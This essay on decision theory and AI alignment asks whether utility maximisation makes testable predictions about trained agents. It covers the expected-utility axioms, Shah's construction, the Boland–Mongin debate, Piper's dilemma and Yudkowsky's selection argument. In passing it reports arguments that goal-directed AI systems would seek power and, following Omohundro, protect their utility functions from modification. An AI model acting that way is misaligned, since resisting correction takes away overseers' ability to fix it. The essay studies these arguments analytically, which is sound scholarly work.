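# Whether utility maximisation makes testable claims about learned agents

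## What the claim says and what would make it testable

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Roughly, an agent maximises utility if we can assign a number to every possible outcome so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. This assignment of numbers is the agent's utility function. The theory ordinarily does not limit which outcomes can get high numbers. An agent may value money, friendship or the number of paperclips in the universe and still count as rational, provided its preferences are consistent with one another.

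Writers on AI risk often describe advanced AI systems as utility maximisers. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an influential argument that such systems, under certain assumptions, are likely to seek power in dangerous ways in pursuit of their goals. This argument needs an account of what it means for a system to have goals, and the utility function is the most developed one. Some critics think this account is empty because any behaviour fits some utility function. Its defenders think it makes a real prediction about the systems that training produces. Others think it is false of actual agents and mistaken as a standard of rationality. Choosing between these views requires knowing what a utility function is, what it takes to have one, and what an observer would have to see to conclude that an agent had none.

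### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

A preference is a comparison between two options. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ≼ B means the agent finds B at least as good as A. If A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. Economists have often treated a preference as just a disposition to choose, while most philosophers treat it as a judgment that explains the choice.

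An outcome is whatever the preferences are ultimately about, and a lottery is an option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities. The lottery {pA, (1−p)B} gives A with probability p and B otherwise. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, laid down four conditions on preferences among lotteries:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
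- *Transitivity*: the comparisons line up in an order. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- *Continuity*: some gamble between a worse and a better option is exactly as good as an option in the middle. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison leaves the comparison as it was. For any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}.

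Their theorem connects these conditions to numbers. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of L and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they have different zero points and degrees of different sizes.

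Demski's summary of the axioms for AI alignment researchers states Independence with an "if and only if", while the Stanford entry prints only the forward half. The backward half matters because without it, the axioms allow preferences that no utility function represents. For example, an agent that ranks one certain prize above everything else, and is indifferent among all the other options, including a 99 per cent chance of that prize, satisfies the forward half and the other three axioms. A utility function would have to give the 99 per cent chance an expected utility close to that of the prize itself, but the agent ranks it no higher than the worst option.

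The same entry uses an example to show where the numbers come from. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. That order alone does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the chances until they are indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) must be 1/4·0 + 3/4·1 = 3/4. If Amsterdam were set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be 4, which is the same information on another scale.

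The theory now constrains the traveller's other choices. A 50 per cent chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.375, and a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4. If she picks the Bangkok gamble and her tastes have not changed, she has broken at least one of the axioms.

Agents rarely face lotteries with stated probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for the ordinary case, in which the agent has to supply the probabilities itself. Buchak's *Decision Theory* explains that preferences that obey Savage's axioms determine both a utility function and a probability function, and that the probability function is interpreted as the agent's beliefs. But the theorem needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including assignments that no action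 could bring about. An observer who sees only a handful of real choices has much less evidence, and an odd choice may come from an odd aim or an odd belief.

### Unrestricted ends

The axioms do not depend on what the outcomes are. A traveller who ranked Amsterdam first and Cardiff last could satisfy all four just as well. Holmstrom (1983), in *Rationality and Revolution*, describes a corresponding view of rationality, in which reason concerns only means, and an agent's ends need only form a coherent set, with their content left open. She adds that the view is so widely accepted that many of its proponents find it incontrovertible.

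Philosophers call this view Humean. The usual source is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40. Hume writes there that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He thinks a passion can be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that are insufficient for the end.

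It is doubtful that Hume himself was a Humean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that he goes on to blame the false belief in both cases, not the passion. Many philosophers conclude that he recognised no requirements of practical reason at all, not even to take the means to one's ends. On that reading, he has little to say about John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel who wants to live and knows that the window is his only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. The man is plainly irrational, though he has no false belief. The modern Humean position counts him as irrational because it holds that reason judges an agent's choice of means and how well the agent's ends fit together, but never the ends themselves.

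Expected utility theory makes this position precise and extends it to cases where the agent cannot tell which act will lead to which outcome. In those cases, the advice to take the means to one's ends does not settle what to do. Under the theory, as Buchak describes it, the agent should prefer the means that it judges will, on average, lead to its ends. She also warns that consistency and taking the means to one's ends are not obviously the same thing, though decision theorists describe the theory as an analysis of each.

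Because the axioms don't restrict an agent's ends, we cannot predict from them alone that it will want anything in particular, such as to survive or to acquire resources. A single choice between two different things cannot refute the axioms either, since the agent may simply like what it took. If the axioms rule anything out, they rule out combinations of choices.

### Three things "the agent maximises utility" can mean

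On a *representational* reading, the sentence means that the agent's choices are optimal under some utility function. The theorems support only this reading, because they link a pattern of preferences to a function that fits it and carry no information about what goes on inside the agent. Buchak uses "formalism" for the view that utility is nothing more than such a function.

On a *causal* reading, something inside the agent computes or stores values for outcomes, and those values cause the agent's choices. Buchak's corresponding view is psychological realism, on which utility is a real quantity such as strength of desire, though a realist about desire need not suppose that anyone calculates it. The causal reading is stronger than the representational reading, and evidence for the representational reading does not establish it. Buchak cites Lyle Zynda's example of an agent whose beliefs do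 not obey the probability calculus and whose rule of choice is not to maximise expected utility given those beliefs. This agent has the same preferences as one that does maximise expected utility, so we could not distinguish the two by their choices.

On a *normative* reading, the agent ought to maximise utility, whether or not it does. This reading also has two versions. The stronger requires the agent to maximise the expectation of its given utility function, while the weaker requires only that there be some utility function whose expectation it maximises. The weaker version is equivalent to obeying the axioms, and an agent can always meet it by changing its preferences.

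The readings are easy to confuse. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines maximising expected utility causally, as a strategy for making decisions in which the agent assigns values to outcomes, assigns probabilities to outcomes given each action, and takes the action with the highest expected value. The page then reports that, according to the coherence arguments, an agent which avoids all predictable losses must be maximising expected utility in this sense. But the theorems support only the representational conclusion that the agent chooses as if it followed such a strategy.

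### Empirical content

The empirical content of a claim is the set of possible observations it rules out. "It will rain tomorrow or it will not" is always true, but it has no empirical content because it rules out nothing. "It will rain tomorrow before noon" has more content than "it will rain tomorrow" because it also rules out a day when rain falls only in the afternoon.

On the normative reading, the claim that an agent ought to maximise utility does not forbid any behaviour in this sense. If an agent fails to maximise utility, the normative theorist faults the agent rather than the claim. Observation could count directly against the claim only on the representational and causal readings, and whether it can depends on how one sets them up. For example, if preferring something just means choosing it, then any agent that has to choose satisfies Completeness automatically, and the axiom excludes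 nothing. If preferences are judgments, an agent may have no view on how two very different things compare, and the axiom may be false of it. Treating utility maximisation as part of what it is to act at all, as some philosophers of mind have done, carries a similar risk. Buchak argues that if one does so in a way that makes violations impossible, the resulting interpretations of agents become uninformative.

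Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, call a theory of choice *falsifiable* if some observable pattern of choice is inconsistent with it. They call it *testable* if an effective test can take data on choices and, using those data alone, either correctly refute the theory or correctly produce preferences that account for the data. A theory might be falsifiable without being testable if the only way to find out whether some set of preferences fits the data were to try every possible set.

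Alva and Doğan prove that we can test the theory that an agent chooses what it most prefers without searching through possible preferences. Instead, we count x as at least as good as y if the agent ever chose x when y was also available, which is called a *revealed preference*. If these revealed preferences do not reproduce the choices, no preferences do. Suppose an agent picks the apple from an apple and a pear, and the pear from an apple, a pear and a quince. The first choice reveals the apple to be at least as good as the pear, and the second reveals the reverse. So the two should be equally good, and the agent should have been willing to take either when offered only those two. If it was not, the theory is false of this agent. The claim that an agent maximises a utility function rules out more patterns of choice, because it also requires the agent's preferences to be transitive.

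The test assumes that the observer knows whether the agent preferred the apple or chose it merely to break a tie. It also assumes that the observer is justified in treating an apple beside a quince as the same outcome as an apple without one.

### States, actions, policies and histories

The fruit bowls are separate choices, but AI systems mostly act in sequences, where one action changes what is possible next. Describing these sequences requires four more terms. A *state* is a snapshot of the world at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in every situation. A *history* is a whole sequence of states and actions.

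Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot with a parcel. It drives to either a bridge or a tunnel, and from there it either delivers the parcel or brings it back. The robot has two actions in each of three states, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies. There are only four possible histories, because the robot visits either the bridge or the tunnel on each run, not both.

Suppose the robot cares only about where the parcel ends up, and is not indifferent about this. A utility maximiser then cannot have any of the four policies, out of eight, on which it would deliver from one place and turn back at the other, since one of those actions would be a mistake whichever result it prefers. So the claim has content, but an observer cannot test it by watching a single run, because each of the four histories could come from a permitted policy. The observer also has to find out what the robot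 would have done on the other route. The claim's content depends on the assumption about the parcel. If the robot may care about whole histories, each of the eight policies maximises some utility function.

### Why learned agents raise the question afresh

The causal reading is true of a program if the programmer has written a utility function into the code, along with a procedure that searches for the action with the highest expected utility. One can check this by reading the code.

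A learned agent is a system that learned how to act through training. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, an external procedure gives the result a score, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to make the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. Language models also do much of their learning by predicting text, where the training signal measures the prediction's accuracy, not its consequences. Both kinds of training produce a policy encoded in a very large number of parameters, and nobody has written a utility function into it.

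A reward function belongs to the training procedure and may play no part once training is over, although it assigns numbers to what happens, as a utility function does. Suppose that the robot's makers give it a reward of 1 for each delivery and 0 otherwise, and that the tunnel is closed throughout training. A policy that delivers from both the bridge and the tunnel then earns the same reward as one that delivers from the bridge but turns back at the tunnel. Training gives no reason to prefer either policy, and they behave differently only once the tunnel opens. Even if the robot then delivers from both places, it might do so because it represents delivery as something to bring about, or because it has learned two separate habits.

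The claim that the system learned to pursue its reward is therefore a hypothesis about what training produced, and so is the weaker claim that it learned to pursue anything. AI Impacts makes a related point about the arguments that an agent with inconsistent preferences is open to sure losses. It says these arguments apply only to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and that some possible entities presumably have no such preferences.

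## The view that the claim is empty

Critics who think that utility maximisation is an empty claim believe that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, because the theory puts no limit on what an agent can value. A rock rolling downhill does not want to reach the bottom, but we can describe it as maximising a utility function that is highest there. If an agent gives its money away, we can suppose that it values generosity, and if it does so only on Mondays, we can suppose that it values doing exactly that. On this view, someone who learns that an AI system maximises some utility function has learned nothing about what it will do.

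The critics are objecting to the representational reading. They do not object to a claim that names a particular utility function, such as "This robot maximises the number of parcels it delivers", because that claim rules out many policies.

### Shah's construction

The best-known proof concerning AI systems comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, whose *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) responds to an argument about highly intelligent agents. According to the coherence arguments, an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. If people could spot such a mistake in an agent much more intelligent than they are, the agent could presumably spot it too. So a highly intelligent agent should look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and many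 people think expected utility maximisers are dangerous.

Shah replies that every agent looks like an expected utility maximiser. Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, so that we know what it would do after any history. For each history h and action a, define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a run is the sum over its steps. Suppose every run lasts T steps. Each step adds at most 1, so no run is worth more than T. The agent's policy takes the specified action at every step, so it earns T whatever the environment does. Any policy that has some chance of acting differently has some chance of earning less than T and can never earn more, so its expected utility is below T. The agent's policy is therefore optimal, and any policy that might visibly depart from it is worse. The proof does not depend on what the policy is, and it also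 works for runs that never end if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before.

Shah applies this to agents that do not seem to have goals. One is a robot that constantly twitches, and another is an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with A. For the robot, U(h, twitch) is 1 for every history h, and U(h, a) is 0 for every other action a. Over ten steps the robot gets a total utility of 10, while a robot that twitched nine times and picked up a cup once would get 9.

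A third agent has a random policy. We build it by picking a random action for each possible history and writing the results in a table that the agent then follows. For the delivery robot with the bridge and the tunnel, three coin tosses might produce the instructions to take the tunnel, to turn back at the tunnel, and to deliver from the bridge. The robot follows two of these on each run and earns 2. Any robot that behaved differently would earn at most 1, so this one maximises U even though it never delivers a parcel. A robot that cared only about where the parcel ended up could not have this policy.

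Offering the agent lotteries does not make the claim testable. The traveller who picked the Bangkok gamble over the Cardiff gamble broke one of the axioms if she cared only about where she spent her holiday. But Shah's construction treats that choice as another action in her history and assigns it a 1 like the rest, so she still counts as maximising utility.

The proof is easy because we copy the utility function U from the policy. We have to know what the agent does in every situation before we can write U down, so we cannot use U to predict anything new about its behaviour.

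### A gap in the proof and its repair

The proof assumed that all runs have the same length. A commenter on Shah's post noticed that the construction can fail if the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts. For example, a policy that ends the run with its first action earns 1, because that action is the specified one. If carrying on would have made the run last three more steps, the agent could have deviated at the first step, followed the policy at the other three, and earned 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. So the policy that stops at once is not optimal under the function built to rationalise it.

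The same problem arises if the twitching robot has a battery. Suppose the battery lasts for 100 steps and takes one step to recharge. A robot that twitches until its battery is flat scores 100. A robot that twitches 99 times, recharges on its last step and then twitches for another 100 steps scores 199. Maximising the summed function therefore requires recharging, so anyone who relied on it would expect the twitching robot to recharge, but the actual robot twitches until its battery is flat.

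We can repair the construction by assigning utility to whole histories instead of adding it up over steps. A history gets 1 if every action in it is the one the policy specifies, and 0 otherwise. The policy then always earns 1, the maximum, however soon it stops. Any policy that might deviate has some chance of earning 0, so its expected utility is below 1. The robot that recharged gets 0 because it departed from the policy once, however much it twitches afterwards.

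Under the repaired function, every continuation earns 0 once an agent has deviated from the policy. From then on, the action the policy specifies is still optimal, but only because all actions are equally good. The proof still holds because an agent that follows the policy never reaches those situations.

The repair resembles an earlier construction that Shah cites. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines H as the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends and avoids a list of known safety problems. It then describes a reward function that rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. If the environment involves chance, some policy must also be able to guarantee a history in H. A given policy always meets this condition when H is the set of histories it might produce.

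They wanted to train a model of what the user intends and use it to reward the system, not to show that utility functions are empty. The construction assured them that a suitable reward function exists, but they thought this settled little. The model must also be able to represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and the trained system may still behave differently from what the function rewards.

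### Constant utilities and convenient beliefs

Shah's random agent follows a fixed table. An agent that tosses a fresh coin at every step needs separate treatment, because its policy does not specify a single action after a given history. The expected utility of a random choice is an average of the utilities of the actions it might produce. This average equals the highest of them only if they are all equal. An agent that might take any action therefore maximises expected utility only under a function that gives all its actions the same value.

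One simple argument that the claim "this agent maximises expected utility" is empty assigns every outcome a utility of 5. Every lottery then has an expected utility of 5, so every choice is optimal. An agent with this utility function is indifferent between all lotteries. Its preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because it can compare any two lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, and remains indifferent whatever is mixed into them.

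A constant utility function makes every policy optimal and, unlike Shah's function, does not need outcomes that record what the agent did. If the delivery robot does not care where the parcel ends up, all eight of its policies are optimal. We also cannot refute indifference by watching an agent pay for what it gets. If it pays a penny to exchange an apple for a pear, we can infer that it prefers the pear only if we already know that it would rather keep the penny than lose it.

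A constant utility function is a weak explanation of an agent's policy because it makes every policy optimal. We could exclude it by requiring the agent's choices to be strictly better than the alternatives, but this would not exclude Shah's function, which makes a deterministic policy better than every policy that visibly departs from it. Economists who study household budgets instead exclude constant functions by assuming that people prefer more of a good to less, which is a modest assumption but still restricts what goals people can have.

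Even if someone fixes the utility function in advance, we can often get the same result by choosing the agent's beliefs. The traveller's choice of the Bangkok gamble was a mistake only given the probabilities she was told. If she thought the chance of getting to Bangkok was 60 per cent, the gamble's expected utility was 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which beats the 0.4 of the Cardiff gamble, and she chose correctly. Broome's man singing in the burning hotel has no false beliefs because Broome stipulates this, but someone watching from the street does not know it. If the man thinks his singing will put the fire out, he is taking the means to his end.

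Any single choice between options with uncertain results can be explained as utility maximisation in the same way. For any utility function that is not constant, the choice is optimal if the agent is sure that the option it picked leads to the best outcome and that the others lead to worse ones. The only way to rule out this explanation is to limit the beliefs we may attribute to the agent, for example to those that fit the evidence it has seen.

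Several choices together are harder to explain as utility maximisation than a single choice. Suppose someone wants only to end up with as much money as possible. She prefers a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays £10 if it stays dry, so she must think rain is more likely. If she also prefers £20 if it stays dry to £20 if it rains, she must think rain is less likely. No single set of beliefs accounts for both preferences, so we would have to suppose she changed her mind about the weather in between.

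### What Shah concludes

Shah calls the requirement to look like an expected utility maximiser "vacuous", but he concludes only that we cannot infer that an agent has goals from the fact alone that its behaviour maximises some utility function. The twitching robot, for example, maximises a utility function but has no goals. Shah explicitly leaves the notion of goal-directed behaviour to intuition. His examples need only the ordinary idea that an agent with a goal acts to bring about some result in varied circumstances.

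Shah grants that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is useful for showing how to act if one already has probabilistic beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes. But an agent may have no such ranking. Shah objects to defining one by which of two histories the agent would choose if it had plenty of time to think, because we could ask the same about a thermostat or a rock. He argues that it is hard to define choice in a way that includes AI systems but excludes these objects. If we instead infer the ranking from what the agent does, any behaviour will fit some ranking.

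One objection is that the twitching robot is not intelligent, while the original argument was about highly intelligent agents. Shah answers that an agent could have an excellent model of how the world would respond to its actions and still twitch, if the model did not influence what it did. Denying that this agent is intelligent makes having goals part of the definition of intelligence. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but this is a fact about people, or about the processes that produce agents, and does not follow from any coherence theorem.

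This shows only that an intelligent agent without goals is possible. That is a good answer to a claimed proof that intelligence implies goals, but it is much less useful for judging how likely a trained system is to have them.

Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a powerful AI system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Every behaviour maximises some utility function, so if the fear were justified for utility functions in general, every behaviour would be catastrophic. Suppose a function is meant to assign 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst result of this slight error is a sore toe. A slight error is dangerous when it concerns a high-level matter, such as whether people care about their experiences reflecting reality. Only a special class of utility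 functions can be wrong in this way, and these functions lead to goal-directed behaviour.

None of this implies that advanced AI will be safe or that people will not build goal-directed systems, and Shah thinks they probably will build them. He also expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that a system can represent explicitly must be fairly simple. He suggests that we could try to build systems that are not goal-directed to avoid some of the dangers, but the construction gives no reason to think such systems would be useful or easy to make.

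The construction also depends on outcomes that include the agent's own actions. The philosophers James Dreier and John Broome and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have written about the separate question of whether utility theory should allow such outcomes.

### Boland and his critics

Economists had argued for decades before Shah about whether the hypothesis that people maximise utility is empty. Harvey Leibenstein held that people frequently fail to maximise anything, and Herbert Simon that they "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. George Shackle thought that maximising was impossible because nobody could have all the knowledge it required. In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland argued in a paper that criticising the maximisation hypothesis was futile. In his later book *The Principles of Economics* (1992), he holds that the hypothesis is not a tautology and may be false,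 but that no criticism of it will ever succeed. He insists that he is not defending its truth.

*Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) reconstructs Boland's argument that the logical form of the maximisation hypothesis makes it impossible to verify or refute. If there are infinitely many swans, we cannot check them all, so we can never verify that all swans are white or refute the claim that one is black. Boland takes the maximisation hypothesis to be that for every decision-maker, there is something he or she maximises. The words "for every decision-maker" prevent us from verifying it, and the words "there is something" prevent us from refuting it. If we show that a shopkeeper does not maximise profit, he may still maximise sales, leisure, or something we have not thought of.

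Boland's kind of emptiness differs from Shah's. Shah proves that a suitable utility function exists for every policy, so his version of the claim cannot be false. Boland thinks that the maximisation hypothesis could be false but that we could never show it.

The argument from logical form does not work. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, points out that "for every consumer there exists a continuous function that represents his preferences" has exactly the form that Boland describes, and that we can refute it. Suppose that we can observe a consumer's preferences by watching her choose between pairs of bundles of goods. She strictly prefers a to b, finds b at least as good as c, and finds c at least as good as a. A function V that represented these preferences would have to satisfy

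V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a),

which would make V(a) greater than itself. No function can do this, and we do not need to examine infinitely many functions to find out.

Mongin borrows a simpler example from Simon. The statement that there is one number k such that y = kx in every observation allows infinitely many values of k, but two observations can refute it. If y is 2 when x is 1, k must be 2, but if y is 5 when x is 2, k must be 2.5. The weaker statement that for every observation there is a number k such that y = kx fits any data in which x is never 0, because each observation can have its own k. Similarly, utility theory has content if one function must account for all of a person's choices, but not if each choice may have its own function.

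Boland has replied that he was concerned with how economists use the hypothesis. If a critic finds that a consumer's supposed utility function violates an axiom, a defender can always say the consumer was maximising a different one. This may well describe how some economists behave, but it does not answer Mongin's point. When a consumer's preferences form a cycle, no other utility function fits them, so the defender has to redescribe the bundles or suppose that the preferences changed between choices.

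Bruce Caldwell, another economist, raised the second possibility in a reply to Boland in 1983. He agreed that nobody could refute the hypothesis, but thought this was because it does not specify what people maximise. He compared it to saying that everyone maximises "glitch" when no one knows what glitch is. He added that if someone's choices appear inconsistent, an economist can always suppose that the person's preferences or information changed. An experiment therefore tests the hypothesis only together with the assumption that neither changed.

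Dasgupta and colleagues reject the argument about glitch. A person whose choices go round in a circle is maximising neither utility nor glitch, because no ranking of the options accounts for all of those choices. They think the real difficulty arises earlier, when an observer has to decide what the options are. In one of their examples, a man chooses beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot days, so his choices look inconsistent to an observer who does not know about the weather. The inconsistency disappears if she treats stew on a cold day and stew on a hot day as different options. Any two occasions differ in infinitely many ways, and she does not know which differences matter to him, so she can never be certain that his choices are inconsistent under his own description of them.

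They accept that an experimenter could refute the hypothesis if she controlled every feature of the situation and knew that she did, but they doubt that anyone could run such an experiment. They also recognise their argument as an instance of the Duhem–Quine thesis that every test of a hypothesis relies on assumptions about the test conditions. This makes their conclusion less damaging to utility theory, because the same problem arises in other sciences. A physicist who gets a strange temperature reading can blame the thermometer, but nobody concludes that physics is empty, because she can then check the thermometer. We can check the explanation about the weather too, by offering the man the same meals on several equally cold days. Such checks are often easier with AI systems, because an experimenter can return a system to exactly the same state and change one feature of its input at a time.

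### Piper's dilemma

The philosopher Adrian Piper came to the problem through Hume. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, she criticises the principle of utility maximisation, which she calls (U), as an explanation of everything people intentionally do. She argues that (U) is either vacuous or inconsistent without limits on final ends, the things people want for their own sake.

The argument for emptiness is that any final end can be a source of utility, so we can rationalise any behaviour by supposing that the agent had a suitable end. Piper considers several ways to avoid this. One is to require an agent's ends to form an ordered set, which she calls a coherence set, and to count an action as irrational if it serves a minor end at the expense of more important ones. This seems to restrict which actions count as rational. Piper mentions an agent who gives the most weight to winning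 the lottery, sacrifices everything else to it, and so loses the means to achieve any of her ends.

But we then have to decide what to conclude when someone appears to violate the constraint. Piper imagines Sylvester, who wants to be a dentist, a poet and a rich man. He decides he would be happiest overall as a rich dentist, but then finds himself writing poetry, going to readings, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients, which deeply troubles him. A defender of (U) might claim that Sylvester's priorities have changed and poetry now comes first. But if we allow this whenever someone seems to depart from his priorities, nobody can ever depart from them. The defender might instead deny that Sylvester is really acting when he writes poetry, but this is implausible and has the same result.

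Piper argues that we can count people as maximising utility even when they act on unconscious, self-destructive desires. These desires bring unconscious ends with them, and the action that ruins someone's conscious plans achieves one of those ends. Piper is replying to some utility theorists who argue that (U) cannot be vacuous, because people with such desires fail to maximise utility.

The argument that (U) is inconsistent begins by treating utility maximisation as an end that people really have, in an attempt to give (U) some content. It would be a "meta-end" like efficiency or honesty, which governs how people pursue their other ends. For (U) to be universal, every rational agent must have this meta-end, rank it above all others and be unable to give it up. Piper argues that nothing can meet all these conditions. An agent who ranks one end above another judges that, all things considered,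 pursuing it means forgoing less than pursuing the alternatives would. This presupposes that the agent could give that end up. But by stipulation the agent cannot give up maximising utility, so this end cannot be compared with others in this way and cannot have a rank, even the highest. It therefore both is and is not superior to all other ends. The contradiction disappears if maximising utility is just one meta-end among others, which people may rank below honesty or give up altogether, but then (U) is no longer universal.

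The argument for vacuity is sound if we may attribute new ends to someone after every action, as in Simon's equation with a separate k for each observation. If we hold Sylvester's ends fixed, his poetry counts as evidence that he is not maximising utility, even if we let him have any ends at all. The theory can therefore have content without forbidding any ends, but it must limit how finely we describe them. An end such as "to act exactly as I do at every moment of my life", which is equivalent to Shah's function, never has to change and fits everything a person does.

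Piper has a different kind of limit in mind. In another essay, *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, she lists ends that seem plainly irrational, such as spending one's evenings howling at the moon, and objects that the utility-maximising model cannot explain why they are irrational. She may be right, but her objection is to the model as a standard of rationality. A theory that does not rule out howling at the moon as an end can still make predictions about people who do it. For example, if a man prefers howling to reading, reading to sleeping, and sleeping to howling, and we count every evening of howling as the same outcome, he does not maximise utility.

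The argument for inconsistency is weaker. People seem able to rank ends that they could not give up. A mother may be unable to stop caring about her child and still judge, correctly, that the child matters more to her than her career. To compare them, she only has to consider what she would lose by giving up each, which she can do even if she could not actually give it up. The argument also applies only if agents aim to maximise utility. Piper herself allows that an observer could use (U) as a criterion for identifying and evaluating rational action. For example, a chess program may assign values to positions and search for the move with the highest expected value. Maximising expected value is how the program chooses its moves, not one of its ends, so the program does not have to rank it against anything else.

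## The view that the claim predicts how trained systems behave

Shah's twitching robot is a possible agent, but nobody expects training to produce it. Because of this, some people think utility maximisation makes a real prediction, even though they accept that any behaviour fits some utility function. Their claim is only about systems produced by an optimisation process, such as training or natural selection. These processes keep whatever gets good results, and inconsistent choices tend to get worse results.

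### The selection argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. The argument begins with an example of waste. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple, which leaves it with an apple again and three fewer pennies.

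Suppose this happens during training, and the agent's score depends on what it has at the end. An agent that kept its apple would score higher, so the training algorithm makes circular trading less likely, much as natural selection works against animals that waste energy. After enough training, the agent mostly chooses as if it ranked the fruit in a fixed order. If it also avoids similar waste when its choices involve risk, it chooses as if it maximised expected utility. This step relies on theorems that connect violations of the axioms with dominated strategies, and critics dispute how much these theorems prove.

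In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator has a limited budget. Suppose she pays £50,000 to save a life in one ward and turns down a chance to save a life in another for £20,000. She could have saved just as many lives and had £30,000 left to spend on other patients, so this is a mistake even if she doesn't value money for its own sake.

The selection argument avoids two difficulties with inferring preferences from behaviour. If losing pennies lowers the score, training discourages pointless payments whether or not the agent cares about pennies. The score also determines which outcomes count as the same. An apple that the agent got back after three trades scores the same as one it never gave up, so the agent gains nothing from liking the trades themselves.

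Once the outcomes are specified, the prediction rules out many patterns of choice. Three fruits make three pairs, so an agent that always picks the same fruit from a given pair can choose in 2³ = 8 ways. Two of these are circular, so no ranking fits them. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, which gives 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose, but only 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. An agent that fixed its choice for each pair by a coin toss would have about one chance in ten million of matching a ranking.

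Yudkowsky limits the argument to optimisation that is strong and general enough to reliably remove behaviour that an easily computed alternative would beat, and to inconsistencies that are simple enough for people to predict. He concludes that, other things being equal, we shouldn't expect to identify an inconsistency in the agent's behaviour in advance, though the agent may still have many that we can't find. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah adds that an agent might leave a flaw alone because fixing it isn't worth the effort, in which case we should still be unable to find a way to exploit it.

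These conditions make the claim weaker than "trained systems maximise expected utility". They also make it depend on the observer, since a cleverer one might find inconsistencies that we would miss. Someone could still refute the claim by naming a set of trades and correctly predicting that a heavily optimised system will make trades that lead back to where it started.

### Agents that already have goals

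Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Shah's construction is correct but that he is attacking a claim Yudkowsky never made. On her reading, the coherence arguments are about agents already assumed to be goal-directed. They imply that such an agent must be an expected utility maximiser, so researchers know what mathematical model to use for it. They don't imply that every intelligent system has goals.

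Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* has the same structure. Omohundro counts a system as an artificial intelligence only if it has goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. He then argues that such a system will want to turn these goals into a utility function and protect that function from modification. Shah points out that Omohundro assumes the goals at the start. On Kosoy's reading, this is not an objection, because the theory was meant to apply only to systems with goals.

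Kosoy agrees that the theorems tell us little even about these systems unless we add further constraints. Her preferred model of reasoning in complex environments doesn't look much like expected utility maximisation. She takes this as a sign that the usual theorems start from the wrong assumptions, and she wants researchers to look for better ones. But she doesn't want them to give up on goal-directed agents, which she considers both the main source of risk from AI and the most straightforward protection against it.

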